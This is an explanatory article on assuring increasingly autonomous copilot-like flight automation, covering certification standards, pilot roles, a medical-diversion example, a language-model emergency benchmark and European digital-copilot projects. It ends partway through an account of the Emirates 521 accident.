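# Assuring flight automation that has to work like a copilot

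## What cockpit automation does today and what it leaves to the pilots

Flight automation steers an aircraft and controls its engine power without a pilot's hand on every control. On a modern airliner, it does most of the steering between take-off and landing. Two pilots set its course, check that the aircraft follows it, and fly the aircraft themselves when the automation stops working. For more than a decade, manufacturers, airlines and regulators have asked whether one of those pilots could leave the controls for part or all of a flight if automation took over some of that pilot's work.

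Flight automation that acts more like a copilot than an autopilot would need evidence that it is safe. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), written for NASA, examines how to provide that evidence. Alves, Bhatt and three of their colleagues worked at Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, and the fourth, John Rushby, was a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. The paper starts from the present cockpit, where separate systems each do a narrow job and the pilots coordinate them to fly the aircraft.

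### One ordinary flight

An airliner steers by moving surfaces on its wings and tail. Older types link the pilot's controls to those surfaces through cables and hydraulics. On a fly-by-wire type, computers read the pilot's stick or control column and work out how far to move each surface. The Airbus A320 of 1987 was the first commercial transport with a full-authority digital fly-by-wire system, according to the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014). Full authority allows envelope protection, in which the computers limit commands that would stall the aircraft or roll it too far. The flight controls carry out the commands they receive and do not choose where the aircraft goes.

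Control commands often come from the autopilot, which moves the controls to reach and hold a target such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. The autothrottle does the same with engine power, holding either a speed or a thrust setting. The flight management system can supply targets to both. Before departure, the pilots load it with the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds, and it uses these to compute a path between waypoints, a climb and descent profile, speeds and expected fuel. "Sequencing automation" here means all equipment that holds set targets or steps through a prepared plan like this one.

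On an ordinary two-hour flight, one pilot enters the route at the gate and the other checks it. A pilot taxis the aircraft by hand and normally flies the take-off by hand too, while the autothrottle holds take-off thrust. Soon after lift-off, that pilot engages the autopilot, which follows the route from the flight management system. When a controller asks for a turn to keep clear of other traffic, a pilot dials in the heading, and the autopilot flies that heading instead of the stored route until a pilot reconnects the route. If the radar shows a line of storms, the pilots discuss which side to pass, ask the controller, and change the route.

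Near the destination the flight management system computes where the descent should begin, but on most types the aircraft stays level at that point unless a pilot has set a lower altitude. The pilots extend the flaps and landing gear. One of them usually disconnects the autopilot on the approach and lands by hand. (In fog, with suitable equipment on the aircraft and at the airport, the autopilot can land, while both pilots watch it and stand ready to abandon the approach.)

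The two pilots divide this work into two roles. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), defines the pilot flying as the one who controls the aircraft's path at any given time, in the air or on the ground. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. Alves and colleagues add that the pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control and assists the pilot flying. A captain may take either role, and the pilots can swap roles in mid-flight, so each must be competent in both.

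When the autopilot is engaged, the pilot flying still controls the aircraft, but by turning a knob instead of moving a stick. This makes it easy to lose track of which device is controlling what, and the FAA lists confusion about autopilot modes as a known weakness in airline operations. Both pilots have to read the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main display that names the active modes and so shows, in the FAA's phrase, "who is doing what".

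Minor duties can distract a pilot from monitoring. The FAA reports that one airline required a passenger announcement on climbing and descending through 10,000 feet, which took a pilot's attention just when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely. The airline dropped the rule. According to *SAFO Addresses Pilot Flying and Pilot Monitoring Roles*, a 50skyshades trade report on an FAA alert, the agency had earlier found that airline manuals did not always clearly define the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring, and it advised the pilot flying to hand over control before turning to a distracting task.

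The FAA defines flightpath management as the planning, execution and assurance of an aircraft's guidance and control. Today's automation does much of the execution and part of the planning. The two pilots still do almost all of the assurance, which here means confirming that the aircraft is doing the right thing for the particular flight.

### What "increasingly autonomous" means

Automation that would take over more of this work is called increasingly autonomous (IA), a term from a National Research Council committee that set out a research agenda for US civil aviation. The committee defined IA systems as those that perform "more complex mission-related tasks with substantially less human intervention" for longer periods, sometimes far from any operator. They range from autopilots and remotely piloted aircraft to an aircraft that needs no pilot and interacts with controllers and other traffic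 as if it had one.

This definition is relative to a baseline that changes over time. When airliners carried navigators and flight engineers, a flight management system would have counted as increasingly autonomous, but now it is the baseline. The definition also doesn't specify how engineers build the system, and later usage varies on this point. Rushby's slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, describe the term as US aviation's name for systems that use machine learning and advanced AI to assist in flight. The report that Rushby wrote with the Honeywell engineers uses the term more broadly, closer to the 2014 meaning. It gives three ways to build an IA system, only the second of which uses machine learning. Engineers can write detailed requirements for each phase and procedure of flight and program them conventionally; they can train a system on the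 behaviour of human pilots; or they can give it a model of a complete flight from which it plans its actions as it goes.

The competing terms describe different things. "Automated" means that a machine does a task without a person controlling it by hand. "Autonomous", applied to an aircraft, means that the flight does not require a pilot's intervention. The National Research Council chose "require" deliberately, because the UN's aviation body had defined an autonomous aircraft as one that does not *allow* intervention, and the committee thought it unlikely that anyone would design one. "Increasingly autonomous" means that the system does more than an autopilot or flight management system, with less supervision. "Uses machine learning" means that the system's behaviour comes from fitting a model to data instead of from written rules.

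These properties come apart in practice:

- An autopilot holding an altitude is automated and nothing more.
- US reconnaissance drones of the Vietnam era flew pre-programmed missions with no pilot steering them. They were autonomous in the sense above (and so automated as well, as any autonomous machine is), but they followed a fixed plan and learned nothing.
- A model that marks possible damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts uses machine learning. If an inspector then examines the part and decides, nothing in the arrangement flies an aircraft or replaces a pilot's judgement.
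- A copilot system programmed entirely from written requirements, handling radios and checklists for a pilot who remains in command, would be increasingly autonomous without being autonomous and without any learning.

There is no sharp boundary between automated and autonomous systems. The National Research Council describes autonomy as running a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By that description, a flight control computer that repeats the cycle thirty times a second has some autonomy. The Council's committee also found that, among other typical differences, advanced automation "rarely" deals with situations beyond the routine, while advanced autonomy "usually" does. But it warned that no single trait determines whether a system is automated or autonomous.

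### Levels of automation

Engineers have long tried to divide this spectrum into levels. The best-known attempt is the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. Around the middle the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Alves and colleagues place the systems they study at levels 8 and 9. In the scale's usual wording, a level 8 computer acts and reports what it did only if asked, and a level 9 computer reports only if its programming determines that the person should know. That is an odd way to describe a copilot, and Alves and colleagues also call for a system that keeps the pilot informed throughout the flight. The scale measures who holds authority over one decision, so it is poorly suited to describing two parties who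 divide a job and talk about it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scheme that does accommodate this, set out most fully in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA wrote the scheme for AI, but its distinctions apply to any system that shares work with a pilot.

At Level 1, assistance, the system supports a person who makes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1A adds to what the person perceives or works out, and Level 1B helps them choose a decision or action. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system can select and carry out actions, but the person oversees all of it, can override it at any time, and remains accountable. At Level 3, advanced automation, the system has full authority to decide and act. A person safeguards it by remote monitoring at Level 3A and has no part in the operation at Level 3B. EASA (2026) has since added a Level 0 below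 these, for automation that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.

For a copilot-like system the important line runs through the middle of Level 2. In *cooperation* (Level 2A) the system helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal, under a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance. It gives feedback on what it does, but it need not share the pilot's picture of the situation, and communication is not central. In *collaboration* (Level 2B) pilot and system work towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as they go. This requires a shared picture of the situation and a great deal of communication. (EASA is careful to add that the machine has a "situation representation", not awareness.)

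In the agency's example of a descent, the pilot and the system share the goal of managing the flight profile. The system controls speed, using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Each task belongs to only one of them at a time. A present-day autothrottle also manages speed while a pilot handles the rest, but at Level 2B the pilot and the system can renegotiate the division of tasks in flight, within a fixed list of what the system may ever do.

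A system that replaces the second pilot would need at least Level 2B. It might need a higher level for part of a flight, because if the only pilot at the controls fell ill, nobody on the flight deck could oversee or override it. The system would then be doing Level 3 work, even if it had been designed for a lower level. EASA's 2024 paper did not cover Level 3, but a further draft that EASA (2026) issued for comment in June begins to explore it.

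### How regulators approve aircraft systems

Before an airliner type enters service, its maker has to show the regulator that the systems are safe enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to do so in the United States, with categories and probabilities that match the European ones. The analysis is built around failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, rather than the failures that cause them. For example, the loss of all reliable airspeed information in the cockpit is a failure condition, and ice in a speed probe is one of several failures that might lead to it.

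In the functional hazard assessment, the maker works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft were lost or went wrong, alone or together with others. The maker assigns each resulting condition a severity, which determines how rare the condition has to be and how rigorously the maker has to develop the equipment, on a scale of development assurance levels from A down to E.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
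|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too stretched to rely on; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
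| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which in words means that nobody expects it to occur in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. The one-in-a-billion figure is the numerical version, and its origin is humbler than its fame suggests. As the FAA tells it, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That gave a budget of one in ten million for all system causes together. Checking a combined total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

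10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The hundred was a working assumption. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the figure as sufficient. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ also does not make a condition acceptable if experience indicates that it can happen.

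No component is reliable enough to meet such a target alone, so designers combine independent ones. Suppose a catastrophe needs two failures, and one of them can go unnoticed until a check finds it. If that hidden failure is present no more than a thousandth of the time, and the other occurs about once in a million flight hours, the two will coincide at most about once in a billion flight hours. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so much of a safety assessment is a search for a shared power supply, sensor or design mistake that would cause both.

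Design mistakes need separate treatment. Engineers can measure the rate at which a pump wears out, but software does not wear out, and any error in it will appear every time the right circumstances arise. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it looks instead for development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The levels A to E set how much of that work the maker must do, rather than a failure rate.

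Two industry standards describe most of the work. ARP4754, which SAE International last revised in 2023 as ARP4754B, covers the aircraft and its systems. Under it, developers start from the functions of the aircraft, assign levels according to the hazard assessment, and write requirements for each system. They must then *validate* the requirements by showing that they are correct and complete, and *verify* the finished system by showing that it meets them. The standard allows lower levels for some architectures. If a catastrophe could happen only when two independently developed functions both go wrong, the developer may be able to build both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C, instead of both to A.

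DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, covers the software inside those systems. Developers refine the system's requirements into software requirements and then into code. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They also derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Level A has 71 objectives, 30 of which someone other than the developer must check, while level D has 26 objectives in total. Higher levels also require more thorough test coverage. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code allows the landing gear to retract only when the aircraft is airborne *and* the lever is up, three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each one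 false in turn.

The two standards depend on people writing down in advance what the system should do, so they fit copilot-like systems badly and learned ones worst.

### The pilot as the fallback

The safety assessment also includes the pilots. When existing automation meets conditions beyond its certified capability, such as too many faulty or contradictory sensor readings, it disconnects, and the pilots are supposed to "save the day", as Alves and colleagues put it. They identify this handover of authority from machine to human as what current safety approval relies on.

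Under the FAA's guidance, a maker's analysis may count on a pilot's response to a failure if the response needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. The maker has to verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. Specialists and pilots review these points, sometimes with simulator or flight tests. In the 2024 revision, the FAA asks for clearer documentation of the pilot response times that makers assume, following an instruction from Congress in 2020.

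The analysis gives a pump a failure rate but does not estimate the probability that the pilot makes a mistake. The FAA does not consider such estimates feasible at present. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the maker may assume that the pilot will carry out the corrective action satisfactorily. The agency warns against using crew action as a substitute for sound design, but within that limit the maker can rely on the pilot a good deal.

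The severity ranking itself depends partly on the pilots, since the FAA treats a crew's ability to recognise a failure and reduce its effects as a reason to rank the condition lower. If an autopilot disconnects in cruise with an alert pilot at the controls, the workload rises but the flight continues, so the condition might rank as minor or major, and level D or C would be enough for the function. With no one able to fly the aircraft, the same disconnection would prevent continued safe flight and landing, which the FAA classes as catastrophic.

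## Integration: combining separate systems and tasks into one flight

Pilots do more than take over when an autopilot fails. Even on an uneventful flight, they decide which equipment to use for what, and when, and they coordinate the autopilot, radios and weather radar with the checklists and the controller's instructions. "Integration" here means combining separate aircraft systems, procedures and outside information in this way to complete a whole flight.

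Engineers often use "integration" to mean connecting systems electronically, which is different from combining their work into one flight. The flight management system already sends targets to the autopilot, and many airliners show the weather radar picture over the planned route on one screen. The pilots can then see that a storm lies across the route, but they still have to work out which side to pass, whether the detour leaves enough fuel, and when to ask the controller. Adding functions, such as a new autopilot mode, isn't integration in this sense either, because a pilot still has to recognise when each one is needed.

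### The argument from 2018

Today's automatic systems each do a narrow job, and the pilots combine their work. Alves and colleagues argue that a system replacing a pilot would have to do this too. It would need information about every aircraft system and how each affects the others, the tasks and procedures of a complete flight, and an up-to-date picture of the situation so that it can pick the procedure that applies. No current system has all of this. Pilots do, but they learned it through training and experience, and much of it is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't write it down. Engineers therefore have no document to program from, and nobody has a complete set of requirements to check the finished system against.

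A steady fall in airspeed can be a sign of ice on the wings. The drop that calls for action depends on the type and size of the aircraft, and a pilot with experience of that type will probably notice it sooner than a novice. To automate the response, a programmer needs a threshold or a rule for calculating one.

Some tacit skills are easier to write down. The same paper says that a good pilot makes a 90-degree turn by holding a steady 30 degrees of bank, then starting to level the wings about 5 degrees before the new heading. Autopilots have made smooth turns for decades. The judgement of which facts matter at a given moment is harder to write down.

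A machine does not, however, have to hold a pilot's knowledge in the same form a pilot does, as long as it performs as well. Alves and colleagues point out that an IA system could read sensors directly instead of looking at displays, and might spot a faulty reading from trends in other data faster than a crew would. But someone must show that it performs as well as a pilot in every situation a pilot might face, and nobody has listed those situations.

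### The duties of a second pilot

Alves and colleagues used cognitive work analysis to find out what the automation would have to do. This method maps the constraints on a job without prescribing one sequence of steps. They interviewed a consulting pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets and went through cruise, approach and an emergency landing. For each task, they recorded the trigger, the information needed, the output and the pilot's actions.

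The list is based on only one pilot and three phases of flight, and the paper describes it as a representative subset. Some of the tasks reflect that pilot's background. For example, the pre-flight tasks include checking fuel prices, which someone else normally does at an airline. The paper also refers to twelve categories of duty but describes only eleven.

Much of a pilot's work is monitoring. Pilots compare the instruments with one another and with what they see and feel. They also watch the aircraft's systems for combinations of signs. For example, a drop in fuel flow, odd readings for fan speed and exhaust gas, and a loud noise might together reveal engine damage early. Pilots look outside for traffic, cloud, ice and obstacles too. To do the same, a machine would need cameras and radar, and software to interpret their data.

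On the radio, the system would have to pick out its own call sign, understand the instruction despite accents and colloquial phrasing, and read it back correctly. If the pilot flying did not act on the instruction within a set time, the system would repeat it. For weather and rerouting, it would have to select the relevant reports, update the flight plan, and ask the pilot about a better route if it found one.

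Pilots also look things up and calculate. The arithmetic is easy. For a wind of speed *W* blowing at an angle α to the runway:

crosswind = *W* sin α

headwind = *W* cos α

A computer will get this calculation right every time. The pilot contributes by noticing that it is due and using the latest wind report.

Checklists are, up to a point, the easiest duty to automate. Under one draft requirement, a system that detects signs of a fuel leak warns the pilot, opens the fuel-leak checklist, and carries out and verifies each action in order. If an action fails, the system reports the failure and goes on to the next one. Alves and colleagues also want it to assess whether to continue, start again or ask for help, which a checklist rarely specifies.

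Ground movement involves steering, braking, following the controller's route and keeping the wings clear of obstacles. The paper describes an Antonov An-124, a very large freighter, that struck two lighting towers in 2010 while taxiing to its parking place at night, because the pilot could not judge the clearance. The paper's draft rules would keep an aircraft below 10 kilometres per hour when the clearance is unknown, and stop it unless sensors in the wings show more than 10 feet of clearance.

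The other categories are setting the flight controls and navigation, flying by hand, and communicating with the other pilot. Rushby adds talking to the cabin crew, for instance about an evacuation, which none of the paper's categories covers. The omission may also come from the choice of a corporate pilot, since some of the hardest decisions on an airliner start in the cabin.

### A medical diversion in cruise

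Suppose an airliner is at 35,000 feet, 50 minutes from its destination, when a flight attendant calls the cockpit to report that a passenger has collapsed with chest pain. (The case and its figures are invented, but its elements are common.) Airport A is 20 minutes away, and the nearest suitable hospital is another 45 minutes by road. Airport B is 28 minutes away, with a cardiac unit 10 minutes from the runway. At the destination, the hospital is 15 minutes from the airport.

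| Information needed | Where it comes from | What present equipment does | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's condition | Cabin crew, a doctor on board, a medical service on the ground | Carries the calls | Whether to divert, and how much each minute matters |
| Airports within reach | Navigation database | **Flight management system** finds nearby airports on many types, and computes time and fuel to the one a pilot selects | Which airports to consider |
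| Medical help on arrival | Airline operations centre, medical service | Carries the messages | Whether a longer flight gets the passenger to hospital sooner |
| Weather | Airport reports, forecasts, weather radar | Displays it; **flight management system** uses the winds it receives | Whether conditions will hold, and how to avoid storms |
| Runway condition and closures | Official notices, controllers | **Flight management system** stores the runway's length and direction | Whether the runway is usable today |
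| Landing weight and distance | Fuel and loading data, performance tables | **Flight management system** predicts the weight; a performance tool computes the distance from the figures entered | Whether to land above the normal weight limit or spend time burning fuel |
| Fuel on arrival | Fuel sensors | **Flight management system** predicts it | Whether it allows a second approach or another airport |
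| Permission to turn and descend | Air traffic control | Carries the call | When to ask, and whether to declare an emergency |
| New route and descent | Charts, navigation database | **Flight management system** computes them; the autopilot flies them once the pilots have set them up | Whether the route suits the terrain and the clearance |
| Readiness to land | Checklists, cabin crew | Displays the checklist | Who does which task, and when those treating the passenger must sit down |

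Counting both the flight and the road journey, the passenger reaches a hospital in 38 minutes via B and 65 minutes via A, although the flight to A is the shortest. Continuing to the destination also takes 65 minutes, so diverting to A, the nearest airport, wouldn't get the passenger to a hospital any sooner. The flight management system can't make this comparison because it has no information about ambulances.

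Now suppose the doctor thinks the passenger may not survive 28 minutes without equipment that an ambulance crew could bring to the aircraft at A. That favours A again. But A has a short, wet runway and a 30-knot wind at 50 degrees to it, which gives a crosswind of 23 knots and a headwind of 19. Whoever decides has to weigh a risk to one passenger against a smaller risk to everyone on board, and reconsider if the passenger recovers or the wind changes.

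In an appendix, Alves and colleagues list requirements that cover most of the inputs in the table, including weather, fuel, charts, official notices and a contingency flight plan. Only one line covers weighing these inputs, and it requires the system to "compile and integrate resource(s) for weather, navigation, decision making". Meeting that requirement is most of the problem. Some automation makes a choice of this kind. Garmin's Autoland can pick an airport and land a light aircraft there, but it is an emergency function for when the pilot cannot fly, so it does not have to decide whether to continue the flight.

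### Three ways to build the ability

An engineer could write explicit requirements for each phase and procedure. Alves and colleagues propose writing them in a restricted form of English. A typical requirement gives the system's role, a condition and the action that must follow, and software tools could translate it into logic. But these requirements cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and emergencies often fall outside them. In an emergency, US flight rules let the pilot in command deviate from any of those rules as far as the emergency requires, whereas a programmer would have to list the right deviations for each emergency in advance.

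Explicit rules are the easiest to assure because people can check them. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, from a later NASA project, specifies the roles of a human operator and an autonomous copilot in a model that software can analyse. The method then verifies that the team satisfies stated safety properties and that the copilot meets its requirements, and it examines what happens when components fail. This can expose a contradiction or an unsafe handover between the operator and the copilot, but it can't supply a rule that nobody thought to write, such as the one about ambulances.

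Training a system on the behaviour of human pilots could capture habits that pilots never put into words. But the system's coverage depends on the examples, and serious emergencies are rare in flight records. By 2018 researchers had trained systems to carry out emergency procedures, but as Alves and colleagues remark, "they learn only the ones they have seen". Systems trained this way are the hardest to assure, because a trained neural network has no readable design and usually no requirement to test it against beyond the examples themselves.

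The remaining method is planning from a model of the flight. In the diversion, a planner could search through airports, routes and descents and compare the results. It could handle a combination of failures that no written procedure covers. A search can take too long, though, and engineers can't always predict when it will. Whether a plan is correct depends on whether the model is valid and complete, which Alves and colleagues think people could establish.

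They seem too hopeful on this point. By their own account, much of what pilots know has never been documented, and whatever is missing from written requirements will tend to be missing from a model too. A planner with no data on hospitals would choose Airport A even if its reasoning were faultless. Planning reduces one kind of brittleness by letting the system combine known facts in new ways, but it does not help with facts that the model leaves out.

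A real system could combine the methods, for example by using a learned component to understand speech, a planner to find routes, and fixed rules to limit what either can do. Alves and colleagues expected the most plausible systems to be conservative ones that add automation but keep conventional requirements and engineering.

### Language models and the charge of brittleness

The 2018 paper warned that explicit requirements and "especially" machine learning could be brittle in circumstances that nobody had foreseen or the system had not encountered. It discussed a learned copilot trained on pilots' behaviour. Large language models have far wider coverage because they learn from enormous quantities of text, which may well include aircraft handbooks and accident reports.

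*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models as pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit. The models faced 73 emergency tasks, such as engine failures and electrical fires, in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Each model could read instruments and operate switches through software commands while a notional pilot flew the aircraft. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal in the handbook procedure without breaking any of its safety constraints. A run that broke one failed even if the model later corrected the mistake.

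The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. Each model attempted every task three times, and GPT-5.6-sol got 53.4% of the tasks right all three times. That figure would have been about 38% (0.726³) if every task had been equally hard for it and every run independent, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs across all the models, the model achieved every critical goal but left something else undone. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety constraint in under 3% of its runs. Models often omitted a step that they had carried out in another attempt at the same task, so a lack of knowledge or difficulty with new situations doesn't easily explain these failures. Pilots use checklists because they too sometimes skip steps in procedures they know.

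Some other failures came from applying general knowledge where the particular aircraft required something different. After an electrical fire in the Cessna, one model decided to leave the standby battery off as part of the fire procedure, although the handbook called for restoring power. Another mistook an active fire warning for one left over from a fire that was already out. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four models and found reasoned departures from the handbook in 39% of them. Several models gave the same mistaken reasons. On the 20 tasks where these shared reasons were most common, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40% of the time, versus 80% on 20 comparison tasks. Across the twelve models, success rose much more slowly with overall ability on the affected tasks than on the rest.

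These results change the 2018 worry more than they confirm it. The models handled many emergencies without being trained as copilots for those aircraft, which a narrow system trained on pilot recordings could hardly have done. When their reasoning led to errors, they had usually generalised too freely. But every task came from a published procedure, so the benchmark does not test unforeseen circumstances.

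The test conditions were also harder than a real copilot's in some ways and easier in others. The models had neither the handbook's emergency procedures nor a checklist to consult, both of which a real copilot would have. But they did not have to cope with radio calls, a deteriorating flight path or a pilot who disagreed with them. No human pilots took the test for comparison. Stronger models have appeared since August 2026, and they will probably omit fewer steps.

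*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) used a language model more modestly, to guide pilots through cockpit procedures. The system adjusted its visual, spoken and written prompts to the pilots' mental workload, which a sensor estimated from blood flow in the brain. Eight pilots tried it in virtual reality, along with a version that varied the prompts at random and one that offered only a checklist and error correction. With the adaptive version, they spent more time at a suitable level of mental load and finished sooner. Eight pilots are too few to support firm conclusions, and the pilots still had to combine the separate systems and tasks themselves.

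### From Pilot's Associate to present projects

Engineers have been trying to build a digital copilot since the 1980s. The US military's Pilot's Associate was an assistant for fighter pilots, and a later version served helicopter crews. Burian's NASA slide presentation, *Autonomous Task Management and Decision Support Tools*, lists these alongside France's Copilote Electronique, which worked out the consequences of a selected action before carrying it out. CASSY, a 1995 decision aid for civil cockpits, was built on expert knowledge. *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2022) reports that CASSY contained a model of the pilot, assessed conflicts between goals, and tried to recognise the pilot's intentions and errors, and that early tests found it effective.

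None of these became standard equipment on airliners. In 2016 the US research organisation MITRE described the Digital Copilot, which had the narrower purpose of bringing useful information to pilots of light aircraft. DARPA's ALIAS programme, by contrast, gave automation wide control of the aircraft.

Burian partly explains why the broad versions are difficult. An assistant that responds to context has to track twelve kinds of condition, including time pressure, risk, the pilot's workload, the phase of flight, company procedures and the state of the equipment. Its designers must then decide how large a change in any of them should alter its priorities, and who has the final say over those priorities. Burian also rejects automating whatever is easy and leaving the rest to the pilot.

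Europe's DARWIN project, which began in 2023 under the EU's air traffic research programme, SESAR, covers much of the copilot's role. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *DARWIN* page describes one component that monitors the pilot for drowsiness, incapacitation and overload, and another that divides cockpit tasks between the pilot and several digital assistants. The system uses rules so that it can explain its reasoning, which puts DARWIN closer to explicit requirements than to learning from pilots. A project leaflet, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Digital Assistants for Reducing Workload and Increasing collaboratioN*, adds that DARWIN aims to take over the second pilot's job of checking the captain's actions.

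DARWIN has been tested in real aircraft. In summer 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a display for human–machine teamwork with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator. Honeywell then conducted crewed flights with an "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot" and simulated emergencies, as DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) reports. DLR's project summary, *DARWIN*, states that flight trials confirmed lower workload and better situational awareness, but it gives no figures. Even if the claim is right, it concerns how well the system helps a pilot who is awake and in charge, because DARWIN is designed to keep the pilot in charge.

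Evidence from the other European projects is thinner:

- JARVIS, also under SESAR, has an airborne assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a simulator study with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025, which examined trust, workload and the support the assistant gave in different phases of flight. DLR (2025) was still evaluating the data that November.
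- DLR's NICo project compared a Virtual Co-Pilot on board with a Remote Co-Pilot on the ground. Fourteen airline pilots tried them in a simulator, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits* (2025).
- FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, deals with decisions like the medical diversion. It organises the information, compares the options and points out what is uncertain. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA chose it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for aviation AI. The company insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

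Airbus is also looking at language models. The first uses of its May 2026 agreement with the French developer Mistral AI are in documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*.

Companies working on smaller aircraft plan to automate more of the flying. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) reports that the American company Merlin offers its Merlin Pilot as a virtual safety pilot, with autonomous flight to come later. Reliable Robotics is developing automation to taxi, take off, cruise and land a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo, while a pilot supervises from the ground. This automation would handle the ground movement and hand-flying that cockpit assistants mostly don't, but the pilot would still make decisions about the flight as a whole.

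## Situation assessment: establishing what state the aircraft is in

Situation assessment means using sensors and other information to work out what is happening to the aircraft. This has to happen before anyone can choose the right procedure.

Suppose that, an hour into the cruise, the left fuel tank of a twin-engine airliner holds 600 kilograms less than the right. The first step is to gather evidence: the tank readings, the fuel flow to each engine, and the valve positions. The second is to form a model of what could have caused the imbalance. The left engine may have burned more fuel, the left side may be leaking, or the gauge may be wrong. The third is to check each explanation against the rest of the evidence. If the flow meters show that both engines burned the same amount, that conflicts with the first explanation, but a leak and a bad gauge remain possible.

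Prediction helps to identify a leak, because a leak will usually make the difference in fuel between the tanks grow. It also shows whether the aircraft can still reach its destination. The last step is to select the procedure that applies. Feeding both engines from the fuller tank is the usual remedy for an imbalance, but if fuel is escaping near the left engine, this sends fuel from the fuller tank out through the leak.

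Two narrower tasks contribute to situation assessment. Sensor fusion combines several measurements into a better estimate of one quantity, such as the fuel in the left tank. Fault diagnosis finds which part has failed. Neither determines whether the flight should continue, and an aircraft can be in danger even when no part has failed.

Situation awareness is a state of a person's mind. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. These levels resemble the steps above, but a machine can perform the steps well while the pilot's awareness declines. Xu cites an analysis of 18 studies in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload, while people's situation awareness and manual skills declined. A copilot system that assessed the situation silently could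 therefore leave the pilot less informed than before.

### Emirates flight 521

On 3 August 2016, the crew of a Boeing 777 with 300 people on board tried to abandon a landing at Dubai, and the aircraft hit the runway with its wheels partly retracted. Everyone on board survived, but a firefighter died when a fuel tank exploded. The UAE Air Accident Investigation Sector's report, *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), found that the aircraft's systems and engines had performed as designed.

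The commander was landing by hand with the autothrottle engaged. When the aircraft was just above the runway, a tailwind changed to a headwind and the aircraft floated. Its right main wheels touched down about 1,090 metres beyond the start of the runway, and for six seconds one or both sets of main wheels were on the ground. Neither pilot noticed the touchdown. Both were looking outside, and the training manual told pilots to look towards the far end of the runway at this point.

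About 2.5 seconds after the first contact, the commander decided to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The commander believed the aircraft was still in the air and pressed the go-around switch on the thrust levers. The switch makes the autothrottle advance the levers in the air but has no effect on the ground, so the levers stayed at idle.

The commander raised the nose, and the aircraft lifted off with the speed it still had. It reached 35 feet in two seconds, about as quickly as a 777 does with take-off thrust. The copilot's call of "positive climb" was therefore true, and the pilots raised the landing gear because of it. The gear doors opened, which made the loss of energy worse. Airspeed fell from 153 knots at lift-off to 131 knots at the top of the climb, 85 feet up. The commander took this for windshear, a sudden change in the wind, although the recorder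 data show the headwind strengthening during the climb, which would have added airspeed. The commander pushed the thrust levers fully forward three seconds before impact, too late for the engines to respond.

The aircraft had no single test for whether it was in the air or on the ground:

| Function | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Go-around switch | Inhibited below 2 feet if either main gear carried weight, or after 3 seconds below 2 feet | Pressing it had no effect |
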